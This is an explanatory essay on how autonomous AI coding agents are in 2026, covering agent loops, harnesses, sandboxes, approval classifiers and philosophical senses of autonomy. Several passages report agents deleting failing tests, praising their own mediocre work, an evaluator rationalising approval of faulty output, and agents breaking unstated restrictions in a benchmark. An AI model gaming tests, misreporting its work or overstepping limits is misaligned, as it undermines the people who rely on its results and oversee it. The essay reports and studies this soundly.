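# How autonomous are AI agents in 2026? Human-set goals, guardrails and the meaning of autonomy

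## How an AI agent works, and where people set its goals and limits

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can take actions and use the result of each one to decide what to do next. Besides answering questions with text, as a chatbot does, an agent can open files, run programs, search the web and send messages. Programmers were the first to adopt agents. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are both widely used, work inside a programmer's own project, where they read the code, change it and test the changes. The field has no settled definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges this and adopts a definition similar to the one here, based on tools and actions.

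A person can give such an agent a job in the evening and find it finished in the morning. Nobody tells it overnight which file to open or which idea to try, but somebody has chosen the job, decided what the agent can access or change, and defined success. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) lists autonomy among the four properties that make a system agentic, though he calls it "partial and constrained". He distinguishes agents from ordinary software by writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". In *Microsoft AI CEO*, a September 2026 column in Mint, the head of Microsoft's AI division denies that agents have preferences or motivations and describes them as "designed to follow instructions and accomplish goals set by humans". The two descriptions are compatible as accounts of how agents work. They differ on how much it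 matters who set the goal, and partly on the word "autonomy" itself, since it has several senses.

### The agent loop

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the short loop that makes a model into an agent in OpenAI's product. Software first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The software, not the model, runs the command. It then adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which can use the output in its next response. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which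 ends the loop and returns control to the user.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request before it sends its final message. That message ends the agent's turn but not necessarily the job, since the agent may send it either to report completed work or to ask the user a question. Saying that the model "chooses" an action means only that its output determined which of many possible actions came next.

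Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests to see which fail, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The user named none of these steps. The goal, the result that the agent's actions aim at, is for the tests to pass. Finding the file that causes the error is a sub-goal, an aim that the agent adopts because it helps to reach another goal.

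Plenty of older software also works unsupervised. To explain what is new about AI agents, Foster compares them with programs that keep a large group of servers in a desired state. Such a program monitors and corrects the servers day and night, but a developer decided beforehand which correction follows which observation. A present-day agent receives a goal in ordinary language and generates a new plan to meet it. Foster adds that the agent's plans are limited by the tools, interfaces, permissions and computing power it has.

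### The harness, memory and long jobs

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools, memory, instructions, permissions and stopping rules. Developers who build their own agents set much of this in code. Anthropic's toolkit, for example, lets them configure the tools, permissions and cost limits.

The harness also controls what information the model receives. In Codex, the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness resends the job's growing history each time. When that history nears the limit of the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, the harness compacts it into a shorter version and some details are lost. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that instructions from early in a conversation can disappear this way, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session.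 Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes a worse case, in which successive summaries gradually lose the original goal. He considers this the most common reason for the complaint that "the agent went off and did something I didn't ask for". An agent can therefore drift from a human-set goal during a long run without anyone deciding to change it.

Jobs that last for hours or days depend on records outside the context window. The simplest design Osmani describes is a short script that programmers call the Ralph loop. It takes the next unfinished task from a list, builds a prompt, calls the agent, runs the tests, writes what happened into a progress file, updates the list and starts again. The agent begins each round with no memory of the last one, so it reads the files to learn where the work stands.

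An agent can also start other agents, called sub-agents. In Claude Code, each sub-agent works in its own context window and returns a summary to the agent that started it. An engineer at Anthropic built a harness with three roles: a planner that writes the specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running program as a user would and reports faults. The engineer asked in one sentence for a tool for making retro video games, naming a few features. The planner turned this into a specification of sixteen features, including sound effects, shareable links and an AI-assisted level designer that the request had not mentioned. The model chose what to add, but the engineer had told the planner to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features.

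A single agent given the same one-sentence request produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The three-role harness produced one that the engineer could play, at more than twenty times the cost. This is one person's comparison on one request, but it shows that a harness can change how far the same model gets without human help. The right harness also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as collections of assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, which become outdated as models improve. When a stronger model came out, the engineer removed the rule that split the work into short stages and let the generator manage the whole build.

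### Five places where people shape the work

Before anyone types a request, a developer's training has already given the model tendencies that it carries into every job. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so an agent's habit of stopping to consult its user is partly the result of a company's decision. Models also have habits that nobody appears to have wanted. The engineer who built the three-role harness found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work.

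The next layer is the standing instructions from the product's developer or from an operator, the business that deploys it. Codex ranks every item in the prompt, and Bolin lists the ranks in decreasing order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. OpenAI's servers control the system message. Users can be unaware of this layer. Anthropic tells them that if Claude follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a line that credits Claude as co-author of a change, the rule may come from text that Claude Code inserts on its own. Instructions can also have effects that their writer did not foresee. In an experiment on web design, the engineer at Anthropic included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" and found that it pushed the results towards one particular look.

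The user's request may be a page of requirements or half a line. The shorter it is, the more the agent has to fill in. With some set-ups a person does not write the individual request at all. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts loops by what starts them, what stops them and which part of the work the person hands over:

| Kind of loop | What starts it | What ends it | What the person hands over |
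|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A user's prompt | The model judges that it has finished or needs more information | The checking |
| Goal-based | A user's prompt | The agent reaches the goal or runs out of permitted attempts | The decision to stop |
| Time-based | A time interval | The work is complete or the user cancels it | The trigger |
| Proactive | An event or a schedule | Each task ends at its goal; the routine runs until someone turns it off | The prompt |

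In Anthropic's example of a proactive loop, a routine checks a message channel every hour for bug reports, and agents sort, fix and answer any they find. No one asks for any particular repair, but a person wrote the routine that assigns bug reports to the agents.

Permissions and approvals are the fourth place, and they include most guardrails. A guardrail is any limit people place on an agent's actions, whether through permissions, isolation, approval steps, monitoring or training the model to refuse. Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated area that restricts which files and networks the commands can reach. The harness also adds a message to the prompt that describes the sandbox and explains when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox restricts the commands even if the model ignores this message. However, it covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools that the user connects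 from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

An approval step puts a human in the loop, which means that a person approves, steers or reviews the agent's actions while it works. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that 73% of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents had a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission, although they reject 39% of Claude's plans. In a controlled study, the company paid 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers were not guarding their own projects, and Anthropic had a product to justify, so the gap may be narrower in ordinary work. Even so, the figures suggest that people sometimes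 click "approve" without making a decision.

Since August 2026 the classifier has been the default for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. It lets most actions through and blocks the risky ones. The harness goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People now make fewer decisions about single actions and more about the rules the classifier applies.

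The fifth place is the test of success. Osmani advises writing down what "done" means before the agent starts, so that it cannot change the definition partway through. Claude Code has a command that lets the user set a condition, such as a page-speed score of 90 within five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it hasn't been met. Some harnesses also include the rule that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", because agents often delete failing tests.

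People can also delegate part of the test. In the three-role harness, the generator and the evaluator agreed before each stage on what would count as finished, and for one stage they drew up 27 criteria. The engineer had written the broader standards behind these criteria. Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but then gave reasons for approving the work anyway, so the engineer read its logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds, until its judgements were reasonably close to the engineer's.

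### One request followed through the loop

Suppose an engineer at a small software company tells an AI agent, "Make the nightly build twice as fast." The nightly build is an automatic job that assembles the latest version of the company's program every night and runs its tests, which takes 90 minutes in total. The engineer has already chosen what to improve (speed, rather than cost or reliability) and how much improvement is enough.

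The harness puts the request into a prompt below the company's standing instructions. One of those instructions is not to change or remove a test without asking. The company's permissions let the agent edit a separate copy of the project, but not access the internet or spend money.

On the first pass, the model outputs a question about whether the build has to be faster on the same machines. The developer's training made a question likely at this point. The engineer answers that the machines will stay the same and that three runs must average 45 minutes or less. This answer narrows the request and gives it a test of success.

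The agent then reads the build's log. Tests take 50 of the 90 minutes because they run one after another. Downloading the same outside components every night takes 25, and assembling the program takes 15. From these figures the agent forms two sub-goals that nobody had suggested: to keep a stored copy of the components and to run several tests at once. The stored copy cuts the download time from 25 minutes to 5. Running tests at the same time initially makes two of them fail, because they write to the same temporary file. Fixing this requires editing those two tests, so the agent follows its standing instruction and stops to ask. The engineer reads the proposed change and approves it, which puts a human in the loop for perhaps a minute. Later the agent tries to download a faster tool for assembling the program, but the sandbox blocks the connection and the agent continues without it.

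When the agent first tries to finish, a second model checks the engineer's condition. The tests now take 32 minutes and the whole build averages 52, which is too slow, so the harness sends the agent back. The agent finds that the slowest tests are all in the same group and spreads them out. The tests drop to 23 minutes and the build to 43. The condition is now met, so the model writes its closing message and the loop stops. The engineer reviews the changes and adds them to the main project.

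If people had made slightly different choices, the same agent could have produced a different result. If the standing instructions had not protected the tests, the agent could have reached 45 minutes quickly by deleting the slowest ones. If the engineer had allowed new machines and the company had let the agent spend money, renting a bigger computer might have been enough, without any change to the code. The agent never had to work out whether the company needed a faster build.

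## Three meanings of autonomy: working unsupervised, choosing goals, governing oneself

The agent that sped up the nightly build did most of the job by itself, but an engineer had set its goal. Whether that makes it autonomous depends on the definition. In robotics, a machine usually counts as autonomous if it can work without supervision. Some computer scientists reserve the word for systems that choose their own goals. Philosophers mostly apply it to people who govern themselves, which is close to the meaning of its Greek roots, "self" and "law". A machine can work unsupervised without choosing its goals, and even a person who chooses her own goals may not govern herself in the philosophers' sense.

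Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, find that the technical use of "autonomy" is descriptive, while its use for human beings is normative. An engineer who calls a vacuum cleaner autonomous is describing how it runs, while a doctor who calls a patient autonomous is usually also claiming that the patient's decision should be respected. A log of ten hours' unassisted work is good evidence for the descriptive claim but has little bearing on the normative one.

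### Working without supervision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a common definition in robotics, "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time". How long a machine can operate alone depends partly on its surroundings. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) notes that until recently engineers could achieve this kind of autonomy only by controlling the conditions in which a machine worked. A robot on an assembly line is reliable because people have prepared everything around it, and the same robot might need constant help in a kitchen.

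Feng and colleagues define an AI agent's autonomy as how far it is "designed to operate without user involvement". Involvement can range from direct control to light supervision, so autonomy comes in degrees, and they divide it into five levels according to the user's role.

The word "designed" makes autonomy a property of the product, whatever happens in a particular run. If a coding agent asks permission before every command and its user approves each one without reading it, the agent's autonomy is low by design, but in practice nobody is supervising it. Anthropic found high approval rates among Claude Code users, which suggests that this happens.

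In this definition, the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. A sub-agent that keeps consulting the agent that started it therefore has low autonomy, even if no person has looked at the work all day. A separate term, operating independence, is useful for describing how far an agent works without human involvement once it has a goal. Autonomy in this sense and operating independence are nearly the same for one agent with one human user. They can differ in a large team of agents, because the agents may supervise each other closely without any human supervision.

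AI companies tend to define agents by their ability to carry out tasks independently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two of these definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's describes systems in which language models direct their own processes and keep control over "how they accomplish tasks". Neither definition requires the agent to choose the task.

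An agent can work independently and still have no authority to decide anything. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents. One of those papers separates technical autonomy from decisional autonomy because a technically autonomous system might do no more than give advice. For example, an agent might read hospital scans all night without help and leave every diagnosis to a doctor.

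### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues distinguish "autonomy" from "agency", which many writers use interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action, because some people deny that machines have real intentions. In practice, an agent has more agency when it has more tools, since each tool adds to what it can do.

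They illustrate the difference with two agents. The first has little agency because it can use only a calculator, but it has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background, processing large numbers of sums without anyone watching. The second has more agency because it has many tools, but it is less autonomous because it keeps asking its user whether its next actions are the best ones.

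Capability is a third property. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, but a benchmark score alone can't show how autonomous an agent is. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak agent can safely run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

Capability does limit how much independence is useful. A developer can remove every check-in from a weak agent, but the user will then come back to broken work, as happened with the single agent that built an unresponsive video game. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability may influence autonomy, but they argue that developers can still choose how much autonomy to give an agent once its abilities are fixed. The calculator example supports this claim.

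Lassiter and Bent draw the boundaries differently. They treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness", the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent. They define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and place the ability to form and achieve objectives in a separate dimension, goal-directed behaviour. More autonomy therefore makes a system more agentic, whereas for Feng and colleagues a system can gain autonomy with no change in its agency. Cheong and colleagues point out that philosophers use "agency" for the capacity to act. Philosophers ask what makes an action intentional and which mental states cause it, and a system's having many tools does not settle either question.

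### Learning as a further requirement

A thermostat also operates for long periods without a human, but few people would call it autonomous. Pianca and Santucci (2022) would call it automatic, a term they use in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* for a system that carries out a fixed set of preprogrammed tasks. Such a system is highly predictable and can't learn from its surroundings or set new goals. Their example is a driverless subway, which may be very sophisticated but only performs predetermined sequences.

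Pianca and Santucci treat learning as the first level of artificial autonomy. People assign the task, but the system has to learn how to do it. A more autonomous robot would also choose which tasks to concentrate on from a human-defined set, and a still more autonomous one would discover possible goals and choose among them.

In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define autonomy in terms of learning. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns. A cleaning robot that learns where dirt tends to reappear is more autonomous than one that follows a route its designer planned. This remains true even if a person watches the learning robot all day, because the definition concerns the source of the robot's knowledge, not whether it is supervised. A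 factory robot that works alone for years has very little autonomy in this sense if a programmer specified its every movement.

Language models fit this definition awkwardly. Developers don't write most of a model's knowledge by hand. It comes from training on a huge amount of text, which looks like learning. But the developer chose the training data and finished the training before the agent received its job, so the result looks more like a designer's prior knowledge. During the job, the agent relies on its own observations. In the nightly build example, it used the log to find which steps were slow, although it may not keep that information for the next job. A coding agent is clearly more autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense than a script that repeats fixed commands. How much more depends on whether training counts as the agent's experience or as part of its design.

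### Choosing goals

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argues that autonomy is a relation, so nothing is simply autonomous. His later lecture slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), specify that one party is autonomous *from* another, in a particular context and with respect to a particular goal or action. He also distinguishes executive autonomy, which is freedom in how to carry out a task, from motivational autonomy, or goal autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. A delivery drone that plans its own route to an address has executive autonomy from its operator about the route, but no goal autonomy about the address.

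Castelfranchi considers goal autonomy the complete or "true" form. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, also favour it and contrast it with independence. Independence is a matter of degree, while in their theory an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot. An agent that needs help can still have this ability, just as a woman who decides to build a house is the source of that goal even if she needs a builder. They accept independence as a useful practical substitute because engineers can measure and adjust it. People may then mistake measurements of independence for evidence about where an agent's goals come from.

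*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives the most exact definition of this kind. It defines an object as a thing that has perceivable features and is capable of actions, and a goal as a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may be somebody else's. By this definition, a cup is an agent while it stores someone's coffee and only an object when it is not in use. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals. Greed, for instance, is a motivation that may lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

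Luck and d'Inverno need motivations to avoid an infinite regress of goals. A cup gets its goal from the person who fills it, and a sub-agent gets its goal from the agent that started it, which got its own from a user. If every goal came from somewhere else, the chain would never begin, so some agents, which Luck and d'Inverno call autonomous, must generate their own goals. They classify ordinary programs as agents but not autonomous ones, because people can ascribe goals to programs, but programs have no motivations to generate new ones. Programmers are autonomous agents because they can change both a program's goals and their own.

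Machines can also qualify. Luck and d'Inverno describe a robot on a car production line that is motivated to fit tyres (achievement), keep its power up (hunger) and avoid breakdowns (self-preservation). When its battery runs low, the robot drops the goal of fitting tyres and generates the goal of recharging. They count it as autonomous because nobody imposed that goal at that moment.

But the robot's designers chose all three motivations. Huber, in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, objects that an agent would still be autonomous on this definition even if an outside force completely dominated its motivations. The robot may also be only switching between goals that its designers prepared, not generating goals. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, rank goal-switching as a lower level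 of agency than goal-generating. Luck and d'Inverno do not specify how motivations produce goals, so they leave open which of the two the robot does.

Robots that learn out of curiosity are a harder case. Pianca and Santucci describe research in which a robot receives only a very general goal, such as increasing its knowledge and skills, and then discovers and sets its own tasks. The robot chooses far more than the drone does, but a programmer still wrote its general goal. Pianca and Santucci reserve "full autonomy" for an agent that can develop its own final goals.

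Huber instead measures autonomy by counting the layers of reasoning and representation that separate an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and plans from outside influence. Each layer gives the agent an opportunity to reject what it receives. An agent that checks whether a plan would erase the computer's hard drive before running it has more autonomy than one that accepts any plan. Outsiders directly control an agent with zero layers, while nobody can influence one with infinitely many, which Huber says would probably be "completely sociopathic". His measure accounts for outside influence, which Luck and d'Inverno's definition ignores. The number of layers is a crude guide, though, because an agent could have ten layers of checks that approve everything.

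Castelfranchi accounts for outside influence by separating goals imposed on an agent, which are written in from outside and leave it no real choice, from goals the agent adopts. An agent adopts a goal because someone else has it, but it needs a motive of its own for doing so. That motive may be altruism, a shared purpose or self-interest, as when a butcher provides other people's dinners to earn a living. Orders count as adopted goals because the person receiving them can disobey. Whether an adopted goal is then the agent's own is a separate dispute.

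### Governing oneself

Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) describes the robotics notion of autonomy as "oddly weak" from a philosopher's point of view. Roboticists assume the machine has a fixed goal, while philosophers generally use the word to mean the capacity to choose one's own goal or principle of action.

This meaning owes much to Immanuel Kant. Pianca and Santucci quote his definition of autonomy as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant contrasts autonomy with heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from something else, typically an object the person wants. Someone who avoids lying because he wants to protect his reputation acts heteronomously, since he would lose that reason if lying became safe. An autonomous person refuses to lie because she acts on a principle that she could will everyone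 to follow.

Kant's standard is stricter than Luck and d'Inverno's. The greedy bank robber is an autonomous agent in their framework because she generates her goal from her own motivation. For Kant she is heteronomous, because a desire determines what she does and her reason only works out how to satisfy it. Choosing its own goals would therefore not show that a machine governed itself in Kant's sense.

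Later philosophers dropped the requirement of a universal law and asked whether people endorse the desires they act on. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he does what he most strongly wants, but against his own will. A willing addict is glad to have the craving. Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. The paper is about free will and persons, but it became a model for many later accounts of autonomy.

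In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He adds that this reflection must be free of influences such as manipulation and deception. Without this condition, a brainwashed person who approved of all his desires would count as autonomous.

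To apply Frankfurt's or Dworkin's account to an AI agent, one has to know whether it has desires and whether it takes any attitude towards them. Its output is weak evidence, because a model may write that it is happy with its goal only because its training made such sentences likely. Many agents review and revise their plans, but changing a plan to reach a fixed goal isn't reflecting on the goal. There is no accepted test of self-government for machines. Ohmura and colleagues say that philosophical debates about morality and free will usually assume the highest of their four levels of agency, in which the agent itself initiates its actions, and that science has never formally defined this level. They propose a mathematical model of how self-determination could be physically possible, but nobody can yet use it to examine a coding agent.

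### Six test cases

The definitions classify ordinary cases differently. Examples include a thermostat that keeps a room at 20°C, a script that copies a company's files at two every morning, a chess engine playing a game, a conscript guarding a bridge alone overnight, a salaried engineer who reports to a manager once a week, and the coding agent that worked on the nightly build.

| Case | Works unsupervised? | Relies on its own experience? | Chooses its final goal? | Governs itself? |
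|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for years | No | No | No |
| Scheduled script | Yes, until something breaks | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, for a whole game | Depends on how it acquired its skill | No | No |
| Conscript on guard | Yes, for the night | Yes | Not while on duty | Depends on why he obeys |
| Salaried engineer | Mostly, between meetings | Yes | Partly, at work | Usually |
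| Coding agent | Mostly, between questions | Partly | No | Not established |

Nobody would call the thermostat more autonomous than the engineer in any sense that matters for a person, even though it needs less attention and so does better as an unsupervised worker. A coding agent's unsupervised hours are more impressive than a thermostat's because the work is harder, and doing harder work is a matter of capability.

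Whether a thermostat chooses its own goal is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Luck and d'Inverno say that a motivation, unlike a goal, is not a describable state of the environment. A temperature of 20°C is such a state, so the thermostat's setting is a goal rather than a motivation, and the thermostat isn't autonomous. But their robot's "hunger" consists of keeping its power at a certain level, which seems very similar to keeping a room at a set temperature. If hunger is a motivation, they need another reason to deny that the thermostat has one.

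Chess engines differ in how much they learn from experience. Programmers and chess experts wrote many of the rules that older engines used to judge a position. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Both kinds choose their own sub-goals, such as winning a pawn, but always play to win.

The conscript and the coding agent both received their goal from someone else. But the conscript has motivations of his own, so Luck and d'Inverno would classify him as an autonomous agent even while he follows orders. In Castelfranchi's terms, he has executive autonomy from his officer in how he watches the bridge, but little goal autonomy for the night. He has adopted the order, since he could desert, although the punishment would be severe.

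Whether he governs himself depends on facts an observer can't see. One conscript stays at his post out of fear and wishes the fear didn't move him. Another stays because he has thought about the war and believes he ought to defend the bridge. They do the same things all night, but on Frankfurt's account only the second endorses the desire that moves him. So a complete record of an agent's actions can show how long it worked without help, but may not show whether it governs itself.

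The engineer's case shows that accepting an employer's goals can add to a person's autonomy as well as reduce it. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) argues that membership of an organisation limits an agent but may also give it powers and resources. A laboratory, for example, lets her attempt projects that she could never afford herself. According to Luck and colleagues, the more an employer trusts an employee with a task, the more autonomy the employee receives in doing it. This is an increase in operating independence, since her manager may check her work less often and still decide which products she works on.

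The coding agent resembles the engineer in how it works and the chess engine in where its final goal comes from. This combination makes the phrase "truly autonomous" very confusing. A company may call its agent truly autonomous because it finishes a job overnight without help, while a critic may disagree because a person gave it the job. They can agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about the label, because the company means operating independence and the critic means goal selection. Adding "truly" doesn't clarify which is meant. Castelfranchi's use of "true" is clear because he first specifies that he means goal autonomy.

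The Microsoft executive's statement in Mint that agents have no preferences or motivations counts against their autonomy in only two of the three senses. If he is right, agents lack what Luck and d'Inverno require for autonomy, and they have none of the desires on which Frankfurt's account depends. They could still work unsupervised for a week.

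## The difference between carrying out a task and choosing a goal

Deciding how to do a job is different from deciding what the job is. The two were easy to separate in the nightly build because the engineer had given the agent a number to reach. Many real assignments are less specific, so the agent has to decide more before it can start.

### Three kinds of assignment

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay about how much of its own work the company delegates to Claude, describes how an employee's assignments change with experience. A new engineer gets a specific fault to fix: "The export button isn't working, please fix it." A more experienced engineer gets a problem and designs the approach: "Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load." The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention: "What should the team build next quarter?"

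Five things can pass from the person who makes an assignment to the person or agent who carries it out:

| What passes over | Fix the export button | Find out why the network slows | Decide what to build next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method | Partly, since the fault leaves few options | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-goals | Few arise | Yes | Yes |
| Objective | No | No | Yes |
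| Standard of success | No, the button has to export a file | Partly | Mostly |

The person doing the work takes over the standard of success more gradually than the objective. Someone building an export button can simply check whether it exports a file, but a slow network may have several causes, and whoever investigates has to judge when the explanation is good enough. Even the team that plans the next quarter works within a budget and a line of business that somebody else chose.

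Anthropic puts Claude roughly at the level of the network problem. In engineering, "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps.

An agent can do a very hard job without having any say over its goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system, without failing a fixed set of correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. People set the goal and the measure in advance, so what they delegated was closer to the export button example than to the slow network one.

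### The goal as an input

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, has a notation for this distinction. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal-conditioned policy as a function that generates the next action from the current state and the goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of related methods, uses the notation π(a | s, g) for the probability that the policy π picks action a in state s when the goal is g. An AI agent never sees the whole state of a project, only the history in its prompt, so π(a | h, g), where h is that history, is more accurate.

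During a job, the goal g stays fixed while the history h grows. In the nightly build, g was the engineer's 45-minute target, and the agent changed its approach once a failed attempt had entered h. Carrying out a task means varying the action a in this way while g stays the same. Choosing a goal means supplying g, which the formula leaves out because the policy π takes the goal as an input wherever it came from. Colas and colleagues note that in standard research on agents with several goals, the experimenter sets the goals. They call agents that generate their own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end".

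The same notation works for sub-goals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes hierarchical reinforcement learning as delegation inside a single agent, where a controller allocates goals to lower-level policies. We can write the controller as π₁(g′ | h, g), which picks a sub-goal g′, and the lower level as π₂(a | h, g′), which picks actions to reach it. The controller's choice of g′ still depends on the original goal g, so storing a copy of the nightly build's components was part of carrying out the engineer's goal.

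Colas and colleagues also split a goal into a compact representation and a function that measures progress towards the goal. For a coding agent, the wording of the request corresponds to the representation, and the test of success corresponds to the function. A person can supply the wording and leave the agent to work out the test.

In a real language model, the goal g has no separate slot in the prompt. It is just more text in the history h, so the notation's separation of the two reflects an observer's point of view.

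### Discretion within a request

Most requests can be met in more than one way. A request to fix the export button, for example, could be met by a small correction to the old code or a complete rewrite of it, but not by removing the button. An agent that chooses between the correction and the rewrite exercises delegated discretion, because it picks from the outcomes the requester would accept. An agent selects a goal when it decides for itself which outcomes are acceptable.

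Discretion of this kind is hard to avoid. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that users state tasks in general terms, so when they delegate a task they also delegate "considerable discretion over how it is performed". *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests how agents handle incomplete requirements from clients, uses a prompt that both permits and limits discretion. The agent should choose a reasonable implementation where the materials leave a detail open, but it should not invent additional mandatory rules.

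The person requesting a task may leave some of its limits unstated. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 tasks. When the instructions omitted the restrictions on what an agent was allowed to do, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full instructions, but kept to the unstated restrictions in only 4.7%. The benchmark deliberately offered tools that broke these restrictions, so agents may comply more often in ordinary work, but they can still complete a task in a way the requester would have forbidden.

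The set of acceptable outcomes is only an explanatory aid. Nobody writes them all out, two managers may disagree about what belongs in the set, and some results are merely tolerable. People also discover what they want by looking at attempts. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of designing a compelling logo, which usually needs repeated feedback from a person. In a job like that, the requester is still deciding which outcomes are acceptable while the agent works.

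### The upgrade that crashed training jobs

Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little more than some text and access to the cluster, the group of computers running the jobs. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, a setting meant to help programmers find faults. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

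| Decision | Who apparently made it | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the crashes as a problem worth solving now | The engineer | Goal selection |
| Let Claude use the cluster | The engineer | Permission |
| Work through running jobs, changing one setting at a time | Claude | Method |
| Narrow the cause to a single setting | Claude | Sub-goal |
| Reproduce the crash before relying on the explanation | Claude | Sub-goal, and part of the standard of success |
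| Treat a confirmed fix as the end of the investigation | Claude, subject to the engineer's agreement | Standard of success |

Anthropic uses the incident to illustrate its most open-ended category of task, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. But the goal can be clear even when the answer is unknown. Although the engineer wrote very little here, the situation left hardly any doubt that the jobs should stop crashing.

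Claude still had discretion over how to stop the crashes. Reversing the upgrade might also have worked, and an engineer in a hurry might have accepted that for the night, but Claude found the flag instead. As far as Anthropic's account goes, Claude never compared this problem with others to decide whether it deserved the two hours. The account describes one success that the company picked out, so it is better evidence of the kinds of decision an agent can make than of how often it makes them well.

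### "Improve the product"

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its software and the instruction "improve the product". Acceptable outcomes might include faster loading, clearer menus, support for blind users or the removal of half the features. An agent that chooses faster loading is technically following the instruction, but it has also made much the same decision as a senior engineer planning the next quarter's work.

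One way to tell discretion from goal selection is to ask whether the requester would care which outcome the agent picked. Few people care which of two equivalent functions an agent uses to fix a button. But a product's owner probably cares whether the agent spent a month on speed or on accessibility, and may have left the choice open only because she hadn't thought about it. The more the differences between acceptable outcomes matter to the requester, the more the agent's choice is goal selection rather than discretion.

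Huang and colleagues tested how agents perform when the goal is unclear or missing. In one task, the full instructions asked for an exact count of the lines in a file, an ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and a third version named the file without saying what to produce. Across five models and four harnesses, agents completed 77.0% of runs with full instructions, 25.9% with an ambiguous goal and 13.8% with a missing one. The lower rates don't show that the agents chose badly, because the scoring accepted only the original task. A sensible summary of a different kind counted as a failure, and so did a run in which the agent stopped to ask, because nobody replied. The researchers estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised completion to 38.0% when the goal was missing. This is still about half the rate with full instructions, partly because many agents never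 asked.

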